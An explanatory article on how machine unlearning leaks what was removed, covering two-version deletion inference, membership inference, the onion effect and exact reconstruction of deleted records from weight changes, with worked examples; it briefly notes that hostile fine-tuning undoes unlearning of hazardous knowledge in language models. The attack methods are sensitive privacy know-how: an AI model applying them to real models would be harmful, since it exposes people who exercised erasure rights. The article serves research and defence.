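# How machine unlearning can reveal what was removed from a model

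## What unlearning does and what an observer might learn from it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if part of its training data had never been there. Researchers took it up in response to privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their data, and AI developers have since studied it as a way to remove dangerous knowledge from chatbots. However, someone who compares the model before and after unlearning, or looks closely at odd behaviour in the changed model, can sometimes tell whose record the developer deleted, and in some cases what the record said.

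### Training, loss and removal

A model learns from a training set, such as patient records, photographs or web pages. A classifier, the simplest kind of model, takes one example and returns a probability for each possible answer, with the probabilities summing to 1. Similarly, a large language model (LLM) takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

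The loss measures how badly the model did. It is most commonly minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that turn inputs into outputs, in small steps that lower the loss on the training set. Loss on other examples falls too, but usually by less, and many privacy attacks in this field exploit that small gap.

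If the developer now has to remove some examples, those examples are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The original model was trained on both. A retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and the unlearned model is the result of the removal. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard test of success, which is that the unlearned and retrained models should follow identical or indistinguishable probability distributions. The test compares distributions because training involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), so two retrainings on the same data give slightly different models.

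Exact unlearning passes this test by construction, because the developer retrains the model without the forget set. A scheme called SISA reduces the compute this takes. The developer splits the training set into separate parts, trains a sub-model on each and combines their predictions, so deleting a record requires retraining only the sub-model whose part contained it. Full retraining is rarely practical for an LLM, so developers turn to approximate unlearning, which uses less compute to update the original model and tries to imitate the result of retraining. The crudest method is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update and moves the weights in the direction that *raises* the loss on the forget set. Many methods add a second term that keeps the loss on the retain set low.

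Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. A retrained model does about as well on the forget set as on similar examples it never saw, which for an ordinary patient or an ordinary paragraph may be quite well. Pushing the unlearned model below that level is over-forgetting, an easy mistake when nobody has a retrained model to compare with. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that LLM researchers generally lack one, and they state a looser goal, that the model should no longer hold the forget set's content and should keep everything else. A model that produces gibberish whenever the forbidden topic comes up could meet that goal, but it would behave nothing like a model that had never seen the topic.

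The standard test compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, so it misses what an observer may learn by comparing the unlearned model with the original. Even if the developer retrains perfectly, the removed record accounts for the difference between the original and unlearned models, apart from chance variation in training. Exact unlearning therefore does not guarantee privacy, and approximate unlearning can leave additional traces.

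### Why developers remove things

The older motive is legal. Article 17, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to erase a person's data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) ranks this right among the data rights that people exercise most often and points to more than 500 final decisions by regulators that concern it.

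It is unsettled how far the right to erasure applies to a trained model. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the disagreement. One group of legal scholars argues that a person can demand full retraining, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. The French regulator, CNIL, holds that a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. If CNIL's view prevails, companies will probably rely mostly on approximate methods, which may leave traces of what was removed.

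The newer motive for unlearning is safety. The developer wants to remove a whole subject, such as hazardous biology, rather than the single person's record that a privacy request concerns. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. They also built an unlearning method that lowers a model's score on those questions while mostly preserving its general ability. They argue for removing knowledge rather than training a model to refuse, because a clever prompt can get around refusal training but can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Current methods fall well short of that ideal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several studies in which a few steps of hostile further training defeated them.

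Copyright is another reason to unlearn, and these removals look more like the privacy case because the forget set is a particular book or article.

### A precedent from search engines

Search engine companies faced a version of this problem before AI developers did. In May 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that they must remove links to outdated or irrelevant information about a person if that person asks. The linked page stays online, and Google hides the link only when the query contains that person's name.

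Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* how much this rule reveals. They started with 283 delisted articles that British news outlets had publicly identified. Google does not disclose who asked for a delisting, but the articles contained only about two names each on average. The researchers searched for each name together with the article's title. If the link did not come up, that person had made the request. They identified 80 people behind 103 of the 283 links. They thought most of the remaining articles probably did not name the person who had complained.

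They then looked for delistings that nobody had publicised. They selected 4,164 articles from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo*, mostly by searching for words related to crime and the courts, and ran the same kind of query. They found that two had been delisted, and the searches also exposed the requesters' names. Xue and colleagues conjectured that an attacker working at scale could find 30 to 40 percent of delisted media links across the EU. This estimate draws on the British success rate (103 of 283, or 36 percent) and assumes that the attacker can get round Google's limits on automated searches.

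Google could prevent this by hiding the article from every query, but many people would call that censorship. Even then, as Xue and colleagues point out, someone who knows the article exists would have reason to be suspicious if it never appeared in the results. Both problems also arise with machine-learning models. An observer can compare two versions of a model, much like searching with and without the name, or notice a suspicious gap in a single version, like the article that never appears.

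### Membership inference and its limits

The basic attack on a model's privacy is membership inference, which means guessing from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Say a hospital trains a model to set drug doses for patients with a particular disease. An insurer already has a customer's age, weight and test results. It feeds them to the model and finds that the loss is lower than for comparable people who were not in the data. The insurer concludes that the customer's record was in the training set, and therefore that the customer has the disease. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example of a patient's record to explain why membership alone can be sensitive.

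Deletion inference goes one step further by identifying which record was in the training data and later removed. The same researchers introduced the two-version attack, in which someone queries both the original and the unlearned model, and found that it can expose a record that was fairly safe when only the original model was available.

Researchers usually score such attacks by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen record from the group the attacker is looking for than to a randomly chosen record from outside it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0. Because AUC averages over everyone, an attack with a modest AUC can still classify a few unusual people with near certainty.

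The best-known formal protection is differential privacy, a guarantee that one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's results only slightly. Write A for the procedure, D and D′ for two training sets that differ in one record, and S for any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

In words, adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. When epsilon (ε) is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about any one person. At 1 it is 2.7, and at 8 it is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak. A common variant adds a tiny constant, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures. Developers usually get the guarantee by adding random noise during training, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

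The definition fits a deletion request well, because D and D′ can be the training sets of the original and retrained models. It works poorly when a whole domain is removed, because the factor grows to e^(kε) for a group of k records. For a thousand virology documents and an ε of 0.1, the bound is e^100, which is too large to offer meaningful protection.

### Four secrets

"Leak" covers several different losses, and an attack that succeeds at one may be useless for another.

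The least harmful thing an observer might learn is that unlearning took place at all. An unlearning trace is any measurable sign of this in a model's outputs, weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports such traces even in answers to questions unrelated to the removed material. A trace harms nobody directly, but a curious person who finds one knows there is something to look for.

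An observer may also learn which subject the developer removed. Deepak, Mou and colleagues warn in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that this can expose a developer's internal policies as well as sensitive training data. For hazardous knowledge, the broad subject is often public, since a company may well announce that it has removed bioweapons material. The exact boundary of what was removed is more sensitive, because a detailed description of it would show what specialists considered most dangerous.

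With personal data, the usual worry is that someone will learn which record was deleted. Deletion inference reveals this, but only to an attacker who already has a candidate record to test, as the insurer did.

The most serious loss is the content of the deleted record, which an attacker can recover without first guessing whose record it is. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) recover deleted records from models so simple that ordinary membership inference does little better than chance against them.

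### Three observers

The information that leaks also depends on what the observer has access to. Some observers can see only the unlearned model, while others also have the original model or saved copies of its answers. Some have the model's weights, for example because they downloaded an open-weight model.

The first two may have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. The outputs may be a full list of probabilities or just a line of text. An observer who holds the weights has white-box access and can inspect activations, compute how each weight would respond to a given example, and run any number of queries without being monitored. Some attacks need the weights of both versions of the model.

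| Section | Observer the attack needs | Secret at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a deleted record by comparing two versions of a model | One who can query both versions | Which record |
| Reconstructing a deleted record from the change in a model's parameters | One who holds the weights of both versions | What the record said |
| Extracting removed text by comparing two language models | One who sees both versions' output scores | What the record said |
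| Identifying a forgotten example from the unlearned model alone | One who has only the unlearned model, in some cases with its weights | Which record |
| Detecting that a language model has been unlearned | One who has only the unlearned model; weights help | That unlearning took place |
| What refusals, nonsense and gaps reveal about removed hazardous knowledge | One who has only the unlearned model | Which subject |

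Researchers disagree about how often anyone has both versions of the model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance typically requires a company to overwrite the original immediately, which leaves an attacker nothing to compare. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) argues instead that users can often query both models to confirm that a removal happened.

The overwriting argument holds against an observer who arrives after the update. It is weaker against someone who saved the original model's answers beforehand, though that person must have asked about the right record before the update. It fails for published weights, because a company cannot take other people's copies offline. Those copies also multiply as people derive new models from them. Graßhoff and colleagues describe chains of such models, in which each model may carry the same personal data and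 its makers rarely know anyone more than one step away.

A developer who uses unlearning for safety may deliberately keep both versions running. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists. Anthropic has worked on GRAM, a method meant to give developers the benefits of many separately filtered models for the cost of training one. The two-version observer is therefore a realistic threat where weights are public or access is tiered, and a weaker one where a company hosts a single model and replaces it overnight.

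## Inferring a deleted record by comparing two versions of a model

When a developer deletes a record and retrains, the model's outputs shift slightly for many inputs, and often most for the deleted record. The two-version attack of Chen and colleagues exploits this. In its basic form, the attacker submits a candidate record to both versions of the model and gets a full list of probabilities from each.

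### How the attack works

The attacker can't learn what a deletion looks like from the real models, because the developer doesn't disclose which records it removed. The attacker therefore practises on imitations, known as shadow models, where the right answers are no secret. The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a shadow dataset that resembles the real training data. Use 80 percent of it for training and set aside the other 20 percent, which no shadow model will ever see.
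2. Train a shadow original model on a random sample of the training part.
3. Delete one record from that sample and retrain, which gives a shadow unlearned model. Repeat this many times with a different record each time.
4. Query each pair of shadow models with the record that separates them. These answers are the positive examples. Query the models with records from the part set aside to get an equal number of negative examples.
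5. Turn each pair of answers into a short list of numbers (the features) and train an attack classifier to tell positive from negative examples.
6. Query the two real models with the candidate record, compute the same features and give them to the attack classifier, which returns its confidence that the record is a deleted one.

Chen and colleagues trained 20 shadow original models on 5,000 records each and retrained each model 100 times, but the attack could work with much less data and training. In a test on census data, it stopped improving at about five shadow original models and 1,000 records per model, and the number of retrainings had little effect.

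### An example with two patients

Suppose a hospital's model recommends a low, medium or high dose of a drug. The original model gives two patients the same scores, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), so that model alone doesn't reveal which of them was in the training data. The hospital then deletes the first patient's record and retrains. The first patient's scores change to (0.65, 0.27, 0.08), while those of the second patient, who was never in the data, change only to (0.79, 0.155, 0.055).

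The simplest way to compare the two versions is the Euclidean distance between their answers, which is the square root of the summed squared differences:

First patient: √(0.15² + 0.12² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.194

Second patient: √(0.01² + 0.005² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.012

The first patient's answer moved about sixteen times as far, so the pair of models separates two people whom the original model could not.

Distance omits a lot of detail. Chen and colleagues compared five ways to build the features. In the table, P_o is the original model's list of probabilities and P_u is the unlearned model's.

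| Feature | Definition | Value for the first patient |
|---|---|---|
| Direct concatenation | P_o followed by P_u | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05, 0.65, 0.27, 0.08) |
| Sorted concatenation | The same, with P_o in descending order and P_u rearranged to match | The same, because P_o is already in descending order |
| Direct difference | P_o − P_u | (0.15, −0.12, −0.03) |
| Sorted difference | The same, after sorting as above | The same |
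| Euclidean distance | Length of P_o − P_u | 0.194 |

Sorting matters when the model's top answer varies from record to record. Sorting always puts the top answer first, so the attack classifier can learn one general rule, such as "a fall in the top answer's probability suggests a deletion", instead of a separate rule for each possible answer. In the experiments, sorted features did clearly better than unsorted ones.

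Whether concatenation or difference features work better depends on how overfitted the model is, meaning how much better it does on its training data than on new data. An overfitted model's raw probabilities reveal a good deal about membership. Concatenation keeps these probabilities while subtraction discards them, and concatenation worked better on overfitted models. The difference features worked better on models that generalise well, where the raw probabilities reveal little about membership.

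### Measuring what unlearning adds

A high AUC shows that an attack works, but the original model might have leaked just as much on its own. Chen and colleagues therefore defined two measures that compare their attack with ordinary membership inference, record by record. For each of n test records, let b_i be 1 if record i was in the original training set and 0 if it was not. Let u_i be the two-version attack's confidence that the record was a member, and m_i the ordinary attack's confidence. Then

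Degradation Count = (1/n) Σ [b_i · 1(u_i > m_i) + (1 − b_i) · 1(u_i < m_i)]

Degradation Rate = (1/n) Σ [b_i · (u_i − m_i) + (1 − b_i) · (m_i − u_i)]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Degradation Count is the share of records for which the second model moved the attacker's confidence towards the truth. Degradation Rate is how far it moved on average.

For example, suppose the ordinary attack gives both patients 0.50. Suppose the two-version attack gives the first patient 0.85, an improvement of 0.35, and the second patient 0.60, which is worse by 0.10. Degradation Count is then 0.5 and Degradation Rate is (0.35 − 0.10)/2 = 0.125. If the second model added nothing, we would expect a count of about 0.5 and a rate near 0. On their non-image data, the highest values Chen and colleagues report are a count of 0.94 and a rate of 0.40.

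### What the experiments found

The experiments covered seven datasets. Adult contains census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Accident contains records of US traffic accidents, which the model classifies by severity. Insta-NY and Insta-LA describe places in New York and Los Angeles by when Instagram users checked in there, and the model predicts each place's type. MNIST, CIFAR10 and STL10 are image collections. The researchers used Insta-LA and STL10 only to test whether an attack built on one dataset would work on another.

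In the main experiments, the researchers trained each original model on 5,000 records, then deleted one record and retrained from scratch. These results therefore apply to exact unlearning. The table shows some of them.

| Data and model | Accuracy on training data / new data | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, two-version attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 0.853 / 0.834 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
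| Adult, small neural network | 0.767 / 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Accident, decision tree | 0.722 / 0.701 | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Accident, small neural network | 0.670 / 0.644 | 0.493 | 0.513 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.508 / 0.439 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR10, DenseNet (a deep image network) | 0.942 / 0.477 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| MNIST, small image network | 0.954 / 0.951 | 0.496 | 0.511 |

Deletion adds the most risk for people whose data trained a model that generalises well. The Adult decision tree behaves almost the same on training data as on new data, so the ordinary attack does no better than random guessing. The two-version attack can work without that gap, as long as the deleted record visibly influenced the model's answer. A person in the Adult data therefore goes from near-complete protection to serious exposure because the developer honoured a deletion request, whereas someone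 in the CIFAR10 data was already partly exposed.

Decision trees show how this can happen. A tree applies a series of tests to sort records into groups, called leaves, and its output is the mix of outcomes in the leaf. The trees in these experiments had at most ten leaves. Suppose one leaf holds 500 people, of whom 400 earn less than $50,000, so the tree outputs 0.8 for anyone in that leaf. If the developer deletes one of the 400, the output becomes 399/499, or 0.7996. As long as the tests stay the same, no other leaf changes, so even this small shift narrows the deletion to one leaf. The attack is not perfect, probably because the output shifts by the same amount for anyone else who falls in that leaf. Chen and colleagues point out that deleting one record can also change the tests themselves, which has a larger effect.

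Low overfitting can't fully explain why some models barely leak. Chen and colleagues cite it as the reason for the attack's weak result on MNIST, but on the Accident data, the tree and the neural network are overfitted to about the same small degree, and the attack scores 0.929 against the tree and 0.513 against the network. Similarity between records and randomness in training probably matter too. Many handwritten sevens look alike, so a model retrained without one of them learns nearly the same thing. Training a neural network also involves more randomness than training a tree. Retraining from a new random start changes every output slightly, and that noise can hide the effect of one missing record.

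These figures probably overstate the risk for large commercial models, because one record in 5,000 affects a model far more than one in several million. Some of the target models also performed poorly, and the DenseNet classified fewer than half of new images correctly. But the attacker needs little knowledge of the target model or its training data. An attack built with logistic regression shadow models on New York data scored 0.926 against decision trees trained on Los Angeles data. Moving from CIFAR10 to STL10 lowered the score more, but the attack on DenseNet still scored 0.813.

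### Newer tests, including language models

In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the attack and later ones under the same conditions. They retrained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from scratch, and the attack's AUC was 0.600 on chest X-rays, 0.723 on celebrity faces and 0.660 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary attack scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on all three. Retraining still leaked information in their tests, but much less than Chen and colleagues' most striking figures suggest.

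The benchmark results are less reassuring for models that return only a label, such as "pneumonia", without probabilities. The 2020 attack's AUC drops to between 0.50 and 0.54 on these models, but two attacks from 2022 scored between 0.70 and 0.95. They use adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to change the model's answer. If an image needs a lot of alteration before its label changes, the model gave that label a high probability, so the attacker can partly recover the missing probability by making more queries.

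For language models, the attacker can compare losses. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, assume a user who can submit a text to both versions and gets back only a score such as the loss. The original model has a low loss on a deleted text because it was trained on it, and the unlearned model has a higher one. On a text that neither model has seen, both losses are high and roughly equal. For example, the loss on a deleted letter might rise from 2.0 to 3.1, while the loss on a similar letter that was never in the data rises from 3.0 to 3.1. The unlearned model has the same loss on both letters, so the attacker needs the original model's loss to tell which one was deleted. Du and colleagues report that a malicious user can confidently identify deleted texts this way.

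Qian and colleagues tested this attack and the 2020 one on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They found that the older attack, which had been used on image models, also works well on this language model.

Approximate unlearning can make deleted records easier to identify by over-forgetting them. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) measured this on 256 passages with a GPT-Neo model of the same size. The attack compares the loss on a passage with the average loss on close variants of it. With no false alarms, it identified 60 percent of the forgotten passages using the original model and 90 percent using the unlearned one. The attack uses only one version at a time, so an observer with both could do at least as well.

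All of these language models are tiny by current standards, and the results may not hold for large ones. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, note that ordinary membership inference does poorly on large language models because unseen text shares so many phrases with the training data. A two-version attack avoids part of this problem because it measures the change in loss between versions rather than the loss itself. But if many retained documents contain the same information as a deleted one, the loss may hardly change.

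### Records that stay in the training data

Deleting one person's record can also expose people whose records remain in the training data. Chen and colleagues tested this by deleting one record from the Insta-NY data and attacking the remaining records. Having both versions of the model helped the attacker slightly, but the AUC stayed below 0.6 for all four types of model. This is expected because a retained record is in both training sets, so the two models should give similar outputs for it.

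The effect is larger when the deleted records are unusual. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) started with 50,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and a strong form of membership inference called LiRA. For a given image, LiRA trains shadow models with and without it and records each model's confidence. It fits one bell curve to the confidences of the models trained on the image and another to those of the models trained without it, then checks which curve better fits the real model's confidence. They averaged the results over 200,000 models to find the 5,000 images that were easiest to identify, many of them strange or mislabelled. They removed these and retrained on the other 45,000.

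They set the attack to raise a false alarm for only one non-member in 10,000. It then identified 1.5 percent of the images in the full dataset, but only 0.1 percent of the 45,000 that would stay. If the removal had not affected those 45,000 images, their figure would have stayed at 0.1 percent, but it rose to 0.6 percent. Removing the most exposed layer of images had exposed a new layer beneath it, which is where the name comes from.

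The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not responsible. They suggest that a slightly odd image can be harder to identify when the training data also contains odder images that resemble it. To check this, they measured the attacker's advantage (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect attack) on ten of the images that had become much easier to identify. Removing all 5,000 exposed images had raised the advantage from 0.42 to 0.80 on average. Removing just the 25 most influential images for each target produced more than half of that increase.

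Under the right to erasure, the people whose data is most exposed have the most reason to ask for deletion, and granting their requests may expose the next group. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could deliberately have chosen records deleted to expose a particular person. This would be hard in practice, because the attacker would need the right to withdraw those records and would have to know which ones protect the target. The researchers worked that out from a very large number of trained models.

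The onion effect shows up in the retrained model alone. *Dual-View Inference Attack*, which the AAAI conference published in March 2026, adds the comparison with the original. Its attacker asks for 5 percent of the training data to be deleted, queries the model before and after, and uses the answers to find out who else is in the data. For each candidate, the attack computes

Δ = (unlearned model's probability for the correct label) − (original model's probability for it)

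Here, unlike in the deletion attack, a *small* change suggests membership. Both models have memorised a retained image, so its probability changes little. For an image that neither model has seen, the probability depends on what they learned from similar images. Some of those have been deleted, so it tends to change more. The attack rescales Δ as log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), so that it can take any real value, and fits bell curves to the values from shadow models. A candidate counts as a member if the curve for retained images fits its value better than the curve for unseen ones.

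The paper also describes the advantage of a second model in terms of information. It defines the privacy knowledge gain as

Gain = I(M; s_o, s_u) − I(M; s)

M is whether the candidates are members, s_o and s_u are the two models' answers, and s is either answer alone. I is mutual information, which measures how much the answers reduce the attacker's uncertainty about M. The paper proves that the gain is positive exactly when the change between the two models follows a different distribution for members and non-members, assuming the change contains something a single answer doesn't already reveal.

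*Dual-View Inference Attack* reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on members and non-members, so guessing scores 0.5. Using both versions of the model, the attack scored 0.91 and 0.94 against two image networks on CIFAR10, and 0.82 against both on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. With the unlearned model alone, the scores were 0.83 and 0.86 on CIFAR10 and about 0.70 on SVHN. Having both versions therefore added about 8 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 12 on SVHN.

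One of the CIFAR10 results looks inflated. Retraining without 5 percent of the data cut that network's accuracy on new images from 81 to 67 percent, a surprisingly large drop. A badly retrained model would answer differently on unseen images for reasons that have little to do with the deletion. But the effect is probably real, because on SVHN the attack still gained 12 points even though accuracy fell by less than one point.

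These figures are far above the AUC of less than 0.6 that Chen and colleagues found, probably for two reasons. They deleted a single record, while the attacker in the newer study removes one in twenty. The newer study's networks had also completely memorised their training images, with 100 percent accuracy on the retained images before and after the deletion.

Fu and colleagues combined the two questions in one attack, which sorts each candidate into deleted, retained or never seen. The attack uses only the probability of the correct label under each model. For some of its tests it feeds the attack classifier both the sum and the difference of the two probabilities, and an invented example shows why it needs both:

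| Record | Original | Unlearned | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Deleted | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| Never seen | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 |

The difference between the two versions' confidence in a record singles out deleted records, but it cannot separate records that stayed in the training set from records that were never in it. The sum of the two confidences can, because a model is usually more confident about records it trained on. In real data the groups overlap, and a never-seen record can easily have the same sum as a deleted one.

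The researchers scored the attack with F1, which combines the share of a group's records that the attack finds with the share of its predictions for that group that are correct. Against a retrained ResNet-18, the overall F1 was 59 percent on CINIC-10, 80 percent on CIFAR-100 and 93 percent on TinyImageNet. Random guessing among three equal groups would give 33 percent. Against Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters that the researchers had trained to classify sentences by sentiment, the overall F1 was 74 percent after retraining and 69 percent after gradient ascent. Overfitting helps the attacker, and this model was badly overfitted, with 99 percent accuracy on its training sentences and 46 percent on new ones.

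Fu and colleagues also conclude that unlearning makes the retained records easier to identify, even without the original model. An existing membership attack identified 80 percent of retained CIFAR-10 images as members before retraining and more than 90 percent afterwards. But these figures don't count non-members wrongly labelled as members, so an attack that labelled every image a member would score 100 percent. The rise could partly reflect the attack labelling more images as members, whether or not they were.

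The evidence on ordinary deletions is mixed. Qian and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues each removed a random 10 percent of the training data. The first group found that many retained images became easier to identify, while the second found that the attack's overall success barely changed. These findings can both be true if some images become more exposed and others less. Carlini and colleagues' test is more informative about the average because it accounts for false alarms. It suggests that random deletions do little harm to the remaining people as a group when an observer sees only the new model, and that the danger comes from removing outliers or letting someone compare versions.

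### Would anyone have kept the old answers?

An attacker who relies on saved answers must have queried the model about the deleted record before the update. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because anyone can query an online model at any time and store the results. However, an attacker usually has no warning that a deletion is coming.

The most likely observer is probably someone who already runs the same records through the model for work. An insurer that scores all its customers every month and keeps the results has the old model's scores without having planned an attack. It would only have to notice that one customer's score jumped after an update.

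Even then, the attack's usefulness depends on whether the insurer is checking one customer or searching through all of them. Suppose the attack catches 90 percent of deleted records and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If ten of the insurer's 10,000 customers had their records deleted, the attack would flag about nine of them, along with roughly 500 others, so the insurer would learn little about any one person. But if it already thought there was an even chance that a particular customer had asked for deletion, a positive result would raise that chance to about 95 percent. AUC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on how rare deletions are. Fu and colleagues found that their attack did noticeably worse when deleted records were much rarer than the others.

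The observer also has to query the model shortly before and after the deletion. If the developer processes other requests in between, their effects mix with the target's. On the Insta-NY data, the attack on logistic regression kept an AUC of at least 0.84 with fewer than ten versions in between, and weakened as the number grew. Adding new records during the same update made only a slight difference. Chen and colleagues did not test the attack when a company replaces its model with an entirely new design, as AI companies often do. Such a change would alter nearly every answer and probably hide a single deletion.

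The attacker in *Dual-View Inference Attack* can time the attack better, because they request the deletion themselves. They know roughly when it will happen and can query the model on other people's records beforehand. But the attacker has to withdraw a large share of the data. The attack still worked well at 2.5 percent, which would be 25,000 records for a model trained on a million. A hospital leaving a joint research project might have that many records, but an ordinary patient would not.

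Business partners are in the strongest position to infer a deleted record. Du and colleagues describe collaborators who receive the model's weights under contract and get an updated copy after each deletion. A partner that keeps the old copy can still query it later, so it doesn't have to guess in advance whose record to query.

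## Reconstructing a deleted record from the change in a model's parameters

Deletion inference needs a candidate record to test, but someone who holds a model's weights from before and after a deletion can sometimes calculate the deleted record directly. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model whose answers reveal the sum of all its training records. When the data covers many people, the sum reveals little about any one of them. But if the developer deletes one record and retrains, the sum changes by exactly that record, and anyone who has both sums can recover it by subtraction.

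The weights of a real model don't give such a sum directly, but those of a linear regression come close. Bertran and colleagues recover the deleted record almost perfectly using only the weights from before and after the deletion and some similar public data. The developer in their experiments retrains the model from scratch, so the attack does not depend on any flaw in the unlearning.

### Solving for the deleted record

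A linear regression predicts a number, such as a person's income, from a record's features. The prediction is x·w, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, where x is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The record's label, y, is the true value of the number. One feature, the bias, equals 1 for every record, so its weight shifts all the predictions by the same amount.

Training finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. At that minimum, a tiny change to any weight leaves the error the same, which gives the normal equations:

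C w_old = b

C is a square table with one row and one column per feature. Each entry is the product of two features, added up over all the records. Bertran and colleagues call it the covariance matrix. The list b adds up every record's features multiplied by its label. When the developer deletes the record (x, y), its contribution disappears from both sides, so the new weights satisfy

(C − x xᵀ) w_new = b − y x

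where x xᵀ is the deleted record's own table of products. Multiplying that table by w_new gives x times the new model's prediction for the record. Moving this term to the right-hand side and subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

C (w_old − w_new) = (y − x·w_new) x

The bracket on the right is the residual, a single number equal to the gap between the deleted record's label and the new model's prediction. The right-hand side is therefore the deleted record multiplied by this unknown number. The record's last feature is 1, to account for the bias, so the last entry on the right-hand side equals the residual, and dividing every entry by it gives x.

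For example, take five records with one feature and a bias. The feature values are 3, 3, 0, −1 and −1, and the labels are 7.84, 7, 1, −1 and −1. The squares of the features add up to 20, the features add up to 4, and there are five records, so

C = [[20, 4], [4, 5]]

The original model's weights are (2.11, 1.08). The developer deletes the first record and retrains. The other four lie exactly on a line, and the new weights are (2, 1). The weights have changed by (0.11, 0.08), and

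C × (0.11, 0.08) = (20 × 0.11 + 4 × 0.08, 4 × 0.11 + 5 × 0.08) = (2.52, 0.84)

Dividing by 0.84 gives (3, 1), the deleted record's feature and the constant input for the bias. The new model predicts 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 for this record, and adding the residual of 0.84 gives the record's label, 7.84.

Reconstruction fails only when the new model predicts the deleted record perfectly. The record's residual is then zero, so deleting it does not change the weights.

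### Using public data in place of the training data

An attacker normally can't calculate C exactly, because it depends on the private training records. But C describes how features vary together across many people, and another sample from the same population should show nearly the same pattern. Bertran and colleagues therefore estimate C from public records. The public sample doesn't have to be the same size as the training set, because the final division cancels any overall scale.

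Suppose the attacker in the example finds ten public records, which give the table [[42, 7], [7, 10]]. Its entries are roughly twice as large because there are twice as many records. Multiplying it by the same change in weights gives (5.18, 1.57), and dividing the first number by the second gives a feature value of 3.3 instead of 3. A larger sample would usually bring the estimate closer to 3.

Developers often use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of C but doesn't otherwise change the derivation. The attacker doesn't know the constant, so Bertran and colleagues set it to zero, which adds a little more error.

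### Extending the attack to other models

Many developers leave a large pre-trained network unchanged and train only a final linear layer on their own data. The frozen network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the final layer uses as its features. If the attacker knows the embedding function, the same calculation returns the embedding of the deleted record. The attacker then searches for an input whose embedding matches it as closely as possible.

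Other loss functions have no exact formula for the new weights, but Bertran and colleagues approximate them with a step of Newton's method. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the Hessian, a table showing how the gradient itself changes. At the original weights, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, since otherwise training could still lower the loss. If g is the deleted record's gradient, the gradients of the remaining records must add up to −g. Newton's method estimates how far the weights then have to move to reach the new minimum:

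w_new ≈ w_old + H⁻¹ g

H (w_old − w_new) ≈ −g

Here H is the Hessian of the remaining records' total loss, which the attacker again estimates from public data. The attacker can therefore estimate the deleted record's gradient from the change in weights. For a linear layer, that gradient contains the record. In logistic regression, for example, g is (p − y) x, where p is the original model's predicted probability and y is the record's label, 0 or 1. The attacker recovers x by dividing g by its bias entry, as before.

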